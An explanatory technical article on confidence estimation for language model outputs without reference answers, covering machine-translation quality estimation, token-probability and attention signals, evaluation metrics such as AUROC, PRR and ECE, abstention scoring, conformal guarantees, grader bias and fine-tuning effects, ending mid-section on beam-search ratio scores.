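# Estimating confidence in language model outputs without reference answers

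## What confidence means when there is no answer key

Confidence estimation means assigning each language model output a number that is meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be right, or good. People need this number most when nobody has a correct answer to compare the output with. For example, a tenant who reads no German pastes a line from a landlord's letter into a chatbot, "Die Kaution wird nach dem Auszug zurückgezahlt", and gets back "The deposit will be refunded after you move out." The tenant then asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 and gets the name Arthur Meighen. Both replies read smoothly, but the tenant can't judge from that whether either is right.

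Researchers call a known correct answer, or a human translation, a reference. Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems*, used it to separate two jobs. Evaluation compares a machine translation with one or more references. Confidence estimation predicts the quality of a translation from the source text, the translation and information about how the system produced it. For language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, put the same task in symbols. Let x be the question, f the model and ŷ = f(x) its output. A confidence score is then

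s = S(x, ŷ, f)

and the true answer y does not appear among the arguments. The user picks a threshold γ, accepts the output when s > γ and otherwise rejects it. Many methods compute an uncertainty score, which runs the other way; a minus sign in front turns it into a confidence score.

### Unsure and right, sure and wrong

Much of the literature treats "uncertainty" and "confidence" as the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes them. It defines uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictions, or how widely its probability spreads over possible outputs. There is no correct value to check this dispersion against. Confidence is the model's belief that its prediction is correct. That belief can be mistaken, so testing it requires a reference. Output quality is different from both. It depends on whether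 the name is right or the English translation keeps the meaning of the German, whatever probabilities the model assigned.

A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that after "The deposit will be" the model gives "refunded" a probability of 0.46 and "returned" 0.44. The model is unsure which word to use, and a score based only on the chosen word would be below one half, but the tenant gets a good translation either way. Now suppose the model answers the Canadian question with "Mackenzie King" at a probability of 0.97, and repeats the name in all ten tries. Its uncertainty is close to zero, but the answer is false because King first took office in December 1921, so a method that gives it a high score makes a confident error.

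Liang and colleagues illustrate both situations with a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single stance. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers were consistent but wrong, and they also found signs of uncertainty in the model's internal state that the answers did not show. This is one reason to examine a model's internal state, though one question on a model of half a billion parameters is weak evidence.

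Repeated answers to a question can disagree for more than one reason. The question of who was Canada's prime minister in 1920 is ambiguous, because Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen held it from then on. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected repeated answers to this question in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* Some answers gave Borden and some Meighen, depending on how they interpreted "in 1920". They also asked about the energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five of ten answers correctly started with chemical energy, and the other five wrongly started with electrical energy, because the model lacked a fact about batteries. Statisticians call spread that comes from the question aleatoric and spread that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. A score that only measures disagreement cannot distinguish the two,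 although a user should rephrase the question in the first case and distrust the answer in the second.

Quality also needs a definition. A factual answer is usually right or wrong, but someone still has to decide whether "10 cents" matches "$0.10", and requiring identical strings gives a different result from comparing meanings. Translation quality is a matter of degree. Specia and colleagues doubted that there is a clear line between good and bad translations, so they predicted continuous values, such as the time a professional needs to correct a sentence.

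### Beginnings in machine translation

Confidence estimation came from speech recognition. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, credit Simona Gandrabur and George Foster with the first study of it for statistical machine translation, in 2003. Statistical systems built translations from words and phrases, using probabilities estimated from large collections of translated text. Gandrabur and Foster gave confidence scores to sequences of up to four words that a system suggested to a translator during typing.

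Ueffing and Ney's own measure uses a statistical system's list of its best candidate translations, each with a probability. To score a word, they add up the probabilities of the candidates that contain it in the same position. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "refunded" is the fifth word in the first and the last, its score is 0.7. One extra word early in a candidate shifts everything after it, so they also devised looser matching rules. Collecting several answers from a chatbot and counting how many agree is a similar method.

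*Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) came out of a 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that studied whole sentences as well as words. The team worked on Chinese-to-English output and conceded that it is not intuitively clear what "correct" means for a translation. According to Specia and colleagues, the sentence-level study combined 91 features of the source, the output and the system. It used automatic comparisons with references to label the best 5 or 30 percent of translations correct and the rest incorrect. No feature proved significantly more relevant than the others. The lecture slides *Estimating machine translation quality* (2012) describe a baseline that was hard to beat, which was to assume that machine translation is always bad. This baseline is strong because, if only 5 percent of sentences count as correct, a rule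 that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time.

Interest returned around 2008, when translation systems had improved and the industry had begun to use them. Researchers moved from automatic labels to human judgments of how much correction a sentence needed, and the field became known as quality estimation. Nan and colleagues trace one line of work from Blatz and colleagues to today's language models through perplexity, a length-adjusted form of the probability a model assigns to its own text. Language models handle a wider range of tasks than translation systems did. A few thousand graded Spanish translations can train a score for Spanish translations, but they are of little use for scoring an answer about Canadian history.

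### No reference at scoring time, but labels somewhere

"Without reference answers" describes the moment of use. It does not mean that nobody ever graded anything.

Many quality estimation systems learn from graded outputs. Specia and colleagues had professional translators mark 4,000 English-to-Spanish sentences from 1 (retranslate completely) to 4 (fit for purpose), and fitted a regression to predict the marks for new sentences. On another set, marked from 1 to 5, their predictions were off by about 1.1 points on average, enough to score a 4 as a 5. A trained system can also misjudge unusual cases. In *Linguistic Features for Quality Estimation*, Felice and Specia (2012) trained an estimator on 1,832 translations that people had graded for the effort of correcting them. Only one sentence in their test set had the lowest grade, 1. The source was "I won't give it away", and the translation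 system had translated "won't" as the past tense of "win". The estimator scored the translation above 3.5 out of 5 because its fragments looked grammatical.

Other methods require no training. Wang and colleagues call a score label-free when it uses no true answers, no outside tool and no trained classifier. They contrast it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Their own score follows how a model's internal state moves from layer to layer, but they used labels to design it. They first sorted one model's answers on four datasets into right and wrong and saw that the path was longer and turned less for right answers. They then built the score to be higher for longer paths that turn less. The six datasets on which they tested it include those four, although the test also covered six further models.

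Choosing a threshold also requires labels, and Ueffing and Ney tuned theirs on a separate set of translations. Validating a confidence score always requires labels, whether the aim is discrimination (right outputs score higher than wrong ones) or calibration (stated probabilities match the share of outputs that prove right). Whoever validated the tenant's score must therefore have had many reference answers, even though the tenant has none.

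### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities sum to one. A decoding rule picks a token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or a random draw (sampling). The model appends it to the text and starts the next step. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

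p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the sequence is their product, 0.36. Software usually stores the natural logarithms of the probabilities, known as logprobs. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence's logprob is −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693 ≈ −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

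A language model computes next-token probabilities by passing its input through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the token's hidden state. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

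For the token at the current position, a head computes a query vector q, and for every token it can see, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the aⱼ are the attention weights. If the comparisons with three tokens come to 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and the layer adds a transformed version of that average to the hidden state.

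An attention head's weights are never negative and always sum to one, even when no token is relevant. An irrelevant token can therefore receive a large weight. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads also computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it generates, and any score built from attention has to select among them or average them.

The architecture determines which tokens the attention weights cover. Most transformers built for translation are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder reads the German sentence and a decoder writes the English one. Some of the decoder's heads attend to the English written so far, while separate cross-attention heads attend only to the German. For each English token, the weights of a cross-attention head sum to one over the source sentence, so we can easily check how the decoder distributed its attention among the German words and whether it passed over one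 of them.

Chatbots generally run on decoder-only models, which have no encoder and no cross-attention. The instruction, the German sentence and the English written so far form one sequence, and each head's attention weights over that sequence sum to 1. While the model writes "refunded", a head might place 0.40 on the instruction, 0.25 on the earlier English words and 0.35 on the German sentence, of which 0.28 falls on "zurückgezahlt". The German verb's share is then 28 percent of all the attention, or 80 percent of the attention on the source sentence, and either figure is defensible. This choice doesn't arise with cross-attention, where all of a head's attention goes to the source sentence.

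### What a user can get at

Specia and colleagues sorted their 84 features by how much access to the translation system each one requires. Black-box features need only the source sentence, the translation and possibly some collections of text, while the 54 glass-box features use information from inside the system. In one of their experiments, half of the most informative features were black-box. Language models add an intermediate level of access, because a provider can release token probabilities and keep the rest of the model closed.

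| Signal | What the method reads | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement of confidence | The text of a reply | Any chat interface |
| Agreement between repeated answers | The text of several replies | Any chat interface, at several times the cost |
| A separate quality estimation model | Source and output text | None to the model that wrote the output |
| Sequence probability | The probability of each token produced | An interface that returns logprobs, or the model's weights |
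| Attention weights and hidden states | Values inside the layers | The model's weights, on a machine the user controls |

Token probabilities became less available in 2026. Google had introduced them for its Gemini models in July 2025, and its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request up to 20 alternatives for each token. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although the older 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models.

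OpenAI's support for logprobs varies by model. Its *Create a model response* page still describes an option to include logprobs with the output text, but *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but they also obtained logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Where users posted the settings for a successful request, reasoning was switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from low to max, with no option to switch reasoning off. The vendor blog EvoLink reports that Astra rejects requests for logprobs, which is consistent with logprobs being unavailable when reasoning is on, but the blog is a weak source.

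Anthropic offers a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and returns one reply per request, so a user who wants to compare ten answers has to send the question ten times.

Attention weights are even harder to obtain. OpenAI's format for output text has fields for the text, its annotations and its logprobs, but none for attention. A user can run a closed model's finished answer through an open model and record the attention there, but those values describe how the open model processes the text. The user would need the original model's parameters to compute the attention it used when writing the answer.

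## How a confidence score is tested and used

Liang and colleagues describe a test of a confidence score on graded outputs by its target, criterion and metric. The target is what the score should predict, usually correctness. The criterion is the rule for deciding whether an output is correct, and the metric combines the scores and grades into one number. Papers often don't state the criterion explicitly, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

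### Measuring a score on five answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, and some method scores the answers as follows.

| Confidence score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

The mean score is 0.6, and accuracy is also 0.6 because three of the five answers are right. The two averages match exactly even though a wrong answer scored 0.8 and a right one scored 0.4.

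AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ | answer i is right, answer j is wrong)

Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones, while those at 0.7 and 0.4 score higher than only the wrong answer at 0.2. Four of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls, and the area under it is also 4/6. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that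 about 60 percent used AUROC.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 4/6, although 0.09 would then be a poor estimate of the chance that the top answer is right. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, so it can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a cautious user relies on.

Such a user might decline the least confident answers and look at the rest. Dropping the answer at 0.2 raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.75. Dropping the one at 0.4 as well brings accuracy down to 2/3, because that answer was right. Keeping only the top two gives 1/2, and keeping only the top one gives 1. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarises this curve. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, defines it as

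PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

where each A is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of outputs rejected. The oracle always rejects the worst remaining output, so its accuracy on the five answers runs 0.6, 0.75, 1, 1, 1. Random rejection stays at 0.6 on average. If we approximate each area by the mean of its five points, the score gets 0.703, the oracle 0.87 and random rejection 0.6, which makes the PRR 0.103/0.27, or 0.38. A negative PRR means that the score did worse than random rejection.

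PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations marked from 0 to 100. Rank correlation does too. Spearman's ρ replaces the scores and the quality marks with their ranks and correlates the ranks. For n outputs without ties, with d the difference between an output's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a score ranks four translations 1, 2, 3, 4 and a human ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's τ counts the pairs on which the rankings agree and disagree, here five and one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Both measures treat a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top. *Confident in a Confidence Score* prefers PRR because it gives more weight to high-confidence outputs, which are the ones a user would keep.

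None of these numbers tests calibration. For that, researchers sort the answers into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

If the five answers are split into two bins at a score of 0.5, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.8 and an accuracy of 2/3, and the lower bin has a mean score of 0.3 and an accuracy of 1/2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. Putting all five answers in a single bin would give an ECE of 0, and giving each answer its own bin would give 0.40, so an ECE means little unless the reader knows the binning rule.

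A useless score can also have an ideal ECE. If a method gave every answer 0.6, the model's average accuracy, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. It is harder for a useless score to do well on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The five scores get 0.228 and the constant 0.6 gets 0.24, so the five scores are barely better than giving every answer the average accuracy.

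### When answering pays

A threshold should depend on what an error costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that makes this cost explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the examiner chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

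E = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives E(1 − t) = p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, and therefore

E = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Because 1 − t is positive, answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but by its own formula that penalty corresponds to t = 2/3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, gives the correct figure of 3.

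The tenant with the German letter can use the same arithmetic. If acting on a mistranslated deadline would do nine times as much harm as acting on a correct one would do good, the tenant should rely on the translation only when it has more than a 90 percent chance of being right.

The p in this rule is the true chance of being right, so using a badly calibrated score in its place can lose points. At t = 0.75, a user who trusted the five scores above would accept the answers at 0.9 and 0.8 and score 1 − 3 = −2 points, compared with 0 for declining all five.

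Plain accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer it scores 24 − 75 = −51 per hundred questions, against 22 − 26 = −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Both scores are below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question, although the calculation is a little unfair because neither model was told of a penalty.

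Kalai and colleagues therefore told models the scoring rule in advance. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), with the confidence threshold t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as t rose, but not often enough, and all four had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9 points.

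In a simple confidence check, each model wrote two answers and judged whether they were consistent, and the system declined to answer if they were not. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped it. When the questions stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score. At t = 0, where declining earns nothing, the model used the comparison to pick the better answer instead.

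### Recalibration and conformal guarantees

Many scores are not probabilities at all. A logprob of −1.02 or an attention entropy of 2.3 cannot be compared with t directly. Recalibration converts such a score into a probability with the help of held-out labelled outputs, which are graded examples that nobody used to build the score. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b so that

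p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

matches the grades as closely as possible. If answers with a raw score of 0.6 turn out to be right 80 percent of the time, the fitted curve should map 0.6 to about 0.8.

When a is positive, the curve rises everywhere, so the answers stay in the same order and AUROC does not change. Recalibration can bring ECE close to zero, but it can't fix a bad ranking. In the five-answer example, the wrong answer that originally scored 0.8 would still rank above the right ones that scored 0.7 and 0.4.

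Unlike recalibration, conformal methods provide a probability guarantee for the next case. With 99 labelled questions, for example, the method computes a number for each one that is larger the worse the known right answer fits the model's behaviour. The 90th smallest number becomes the cutoff. If a new question comes from the same source, the number for its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the cutoff. A system that returns every possible answer whose number is at or below the cutoff will therefore include the right one at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce long lists.

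In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) use conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer or decline. The user chooses a tolerated error rate, and the method uses labelled prompts to set a cutoff. They state the guarantee as a bound on the error rate among accepted responses.

A cutoff can meet this kind of guarantee on average and still let through a confident error, because the guarantee applies to the long-run rate, not to individual answers. In their toy example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and nine of ten sampled responses contain Sydney. The basic uncertainty score, which measures how widely the responses spread over different meanings, is 0.55. That is below the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would return Sydney. An adjustment for shaky groups of responses raises the score to 0.62,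 and the system declines to answer.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled cases and the new ones together would make no statistical difference, so a cutoff set on geography questions carries no guarantee for questions about tenancy law. Karimi and colleagues label a response correct when a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, places it close enough to the reference answer. Their guarantee therefore limits errors as defined by that procedure, which may not match what a human would call an error.

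### Automating the confident part of the work

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested an arrangement that many businesses want, in which a program acts on every answer with a confidence score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answered 10,705 test questions and got 81 percent right. Of those questions, 98.5 percent came from SQuAD, a dataset that supplies a passage containing the answer to each question.

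Their own score is a 2,305-parameter probe that takes the model's last hidden state as input. They trained it on automatically graded answers to other questions and compared it with several alternatives, including classifiers given only the text, the average logprob of the answer's tokens and the model's stated confidence.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Share automated at 95% accuracy | Same, on six new datasets |
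|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Average token logprob | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Same model as judge, in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The stated confidence had one of the best ECEs, but no threshold on it could isolate a group of reliable answers, because it took only eight distinct values across all the answers and mostly stayed near the model's average accuracy. The probe's ECE was worse at first, but Platt scaling reduced it from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the AUROC. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, which is a strong reason to prioritize discrimination when choosing a score.

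AUROC alone would have understated the probe's advantage. The scores were fairly close, at 0.88 and 0.80, but at the 95 percent target the probe automated almost three times as much work as the next-best method. For every 1,000 answers, it released about 621, of which roughly 31 were wrong. People had to review the other 379, and 43 percent of those were wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers.

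A threshold chosen to reach a target accuracy on one sample can miss that target on new answers. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing each threshold on nine tenths of the test answers and measuring accuracy on the remaining tenth. The probe met its targets, but a linear text-only classifier set for 97 percent accuracy reached 94.2 percent, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3 percent.

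The results were worse on 8,724 questions from six datasets that the probe had never seen, where the model's accuracy fell to 65 percent. The probe kept much of its ability to rank answers, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but it could automatically accept only 20.7 percent of them at 95 percent accuracy. Even that figure is optimistic, because the threshold was chosen using the same answers on which the figure was measured. With the old threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers dropped from 95 to 88 percent.

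The experiment provides little evidence about how well a large current model can state its confidence, since the judge and the stated confidence both came from a model with two billion parameters. It also provides little evidence about questions that come without a passage. Only 164 test questions had no passage, and the probe's AUROC on them (0.62) was too close to the judge's (0.66) to show which was better with so few questions.

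### The grader can choose the winner

All of these metrics rely on the grades being correct, but in practice a program usually assigns them. Ilia and Aziz found that 61 of the 67 papers they examined relied on automated judges, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human grades.

ROUGE-L is a popular measure for judging whether an answer is correct. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference, in the same order. Its F1 version balances the share of the answer that matches against the share of the reference that matches. Suppose the reference is "Arthur Meighen". The answer "Canada's prime minister in December 1920 was Arthur Meighen" has nine words, two of which match, so its F1 is 0.36. The wrong answer "Arthur Balfour" gets 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, only the wrong answer would count as correct. No other threshold would separate the two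 correctly, because the wrong answer scores higher. Researchers have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

A single grading error can change AUROC substantially in a small test. If the judge marks the top answer in the five-answer example as wrong because it is wordy, only two of the six pairs are in order, and AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Random grading errors pull every method's measured performance towards 0.5 without favouring any method. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that grading errors do favour some methods when the judge and the confidence score share a bias, and identifies answer length as one such bias in existing tests. A sequence probability is a product of numbers below one, so it tends to shrink as an answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1, which is used to judge correctness, also tends to fall with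 length. Some of the sequence probability's apparent ability to detect errors therefore comes from answer length.

One study compared eight confidence methods on four question-answering datasets and four models, changing only the judge that assessed whether answers were correct. The methods' ranking depended on the judge. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer gave a competitive confidence score under judges based on shared words or similar embeddings, but ranked last under language model judges.

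Four people graded each of 450 answers to check which automatic grading methods were reliable. Language model judges agreed most closely with the human grades, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Because ROUGE-L recall does not penalise length, a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers, such as Borden, Meighen and King, in one reply.

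In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with different methods. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer 3,610 to 4,150 questions from each of three datasets, and graded the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini. These are some of the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

| Method | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
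|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (how many independent directions the hidden states use) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Effective rank performs best under one judge and semantic entropy under the other. Perplexity's score fell 31.5 percent from its original 0.852. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 45.9 percent because it divides the loss by the new score. The gap was much smaller for Llama, where perplexity averaged 0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under GPT-4o-mini, so its size depends on how a model phrases its answers. Showing the models five examples of the expected format also narrowed the gap.

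A language model judge improves on ROUGE-L but still makes mistakes. Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with three human graders on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which it disagreed with ROUGE-L. Its agreement score with the humans was 0.72, against 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Because the sample favored hard cases, it does not show either judge's normal error rate. Santilli and colleagues add that a judge could inflate a method's results if the same language model also produces the confidence score, because the judge and the score would tend to be wrong on the same answers.

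Ilia and Aziz measured how the quality of the judge affects the ranking of confidence scores. People graded answers to 300 questions from four small open models, and the researchers used these grades to establish the true ranking of seven scores. They then ranked the scores again using grades from automated judges. With good judges, the truly best score had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. With bad judges, its average rank was worse than fourth in nine of the twelve. Grading errors lower the measured performance of good scores the most, and barely change that of a score that carries no information about correctness.

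A judge's settings matter as much as its type. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia questions, ROUGE-L was a good judge at a threshold of 0.1 but only a middling one at 0.3. Before comparing two published AUROCs, it helps to check whether both papers graded the answers the same way.

### Fine-tuning changes the scores

Even if a confidence score does well in a sound test, that result may not hold after the model changes. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested how this affects twelve scores computed from token probabilities or from repeated outputs. It covered six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task,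 and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant.

That even split arises partly because several of the twelve scores, such as token entropy, measure uncertainty, and the study computed their PRR without reversing their sign. For these scores, a fall in PRR means that the score became more useful. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR rose by 0.626 for average token logprob and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, and both changes are improvements.

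The average token logprob has the right sign, so its results are easier to interpret. It improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on GSM8K, and the largest was 0.473. The comparison has another weakness, because some models were not really attempting the task before fine-tuning. When the study instead used the model after one pass through the training data as the baseline, only two of the 216 combinations became significantly worse.

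Fine-tuning can greatly change how useful confidence scores are, though the evidence does not show that it usually makes them less useful. In one case, PRR dropped by 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next, the largest such drop. The study suggests this is because fine-tuning raised the average token logprob for most outputs, whether or not they improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose without any gain in quality for 51 percent of the test questions, while the opposite happened for 12 percent.

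A threshold chosen before fine-tuning therefore needs to be rechecked on graded outputs afterwards. In one of the study's examples, a model originally gave the correct answer, that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.70. A user who kept a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the right answer and accepted the wrong one.

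## Confidence from probabilities, repeated answers and the model's own statements

Other confidence signals often take less computation or are easier to obtain than attention-based scores. Token probabilities take the least extra computation because a language model already calculates them to generate text.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the output. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, turn it into an uncertainty score by subtracting it from one:

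U(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x)

This is the chance that a second output, drawn at random from the same model, would differ from the first in at least one token.

Sequence probability falls as the output gets longer, because every token has to match. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.35, one of 20 tokens has 0.12 and one of 40 tokens has 0.015. The longest output scores less than a twentieth as high as the shortest, even though the token probabilities are the same. A threshold low enough to accept a good 40-token translation would also accept almost any short answer.

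The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an output of T tokens, this length-normalised probability is

p(y | x)^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

and perplexity is its reciprocal. All three outputs above now get 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction amounts to assuming that long outputs are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption can fail. If a question calls for a name and the model writes a paragraph, the length itself may be a sign of trouble. They also note that the correction has little theoretical justification, although it often works.

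Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the year, with a probability of 0.2. The sequence probability is 0.18, but the length-normalised probability is 0.84. One alternative is the minimum token probability, here 0.2. Other methods weight the tokens differently, sometimes using attention. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested the minimum on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The minimum did very well on Google queries from NQ-Open and poorly on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so the best way to combine token probabilities depends on the task.

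Token entropy takes into account the tokens that the model did not choose. At step t it is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · ln p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over the vocabulary, and the score for an output is the mean over its tokens. The tenant's two questions show how it can mislead. When the model hesitated between "refunded" (0.46) and "returned" (0.44), the entropy was about 0.95, if we treat the remaining 0.10 as a single token. When it wrongly answered "Mackenzie King" with a probability of 0.97, the entropy was about 0.13. The good translation therefore looks seven times as uncertain as the false answer.

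All these scores come from a single output and take almost no extra computation, but they require logprobs. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so a user whose provider returns only 20 alternatives per token has to approximate it.

### One answer in several wordings

A model can also be sure of an answer but unsure how to phrase it, and neither sequence probability nor entropy over the output strings distinguishes this from uncertainty about the answer itself. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The top answer's sequence probability is only 0.5, although the model puts 0.9 on the right city. If "Rome" replaced "It's Paris", the sequence probability of "Paris" would still be 0.5, and the entropy over the three strings would still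 be 0.94.

Translation has this problem with nearly every sentence. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, tried to solve it by looking at many candidate outputs without comparing their meanings. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with a ranked list. One of their scores divides the probability of the best candidate by that of the k-th:

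Ratio(x) = p(y⁽¹⁾ | x) / p(y⁽ᵏ⁾ | x)

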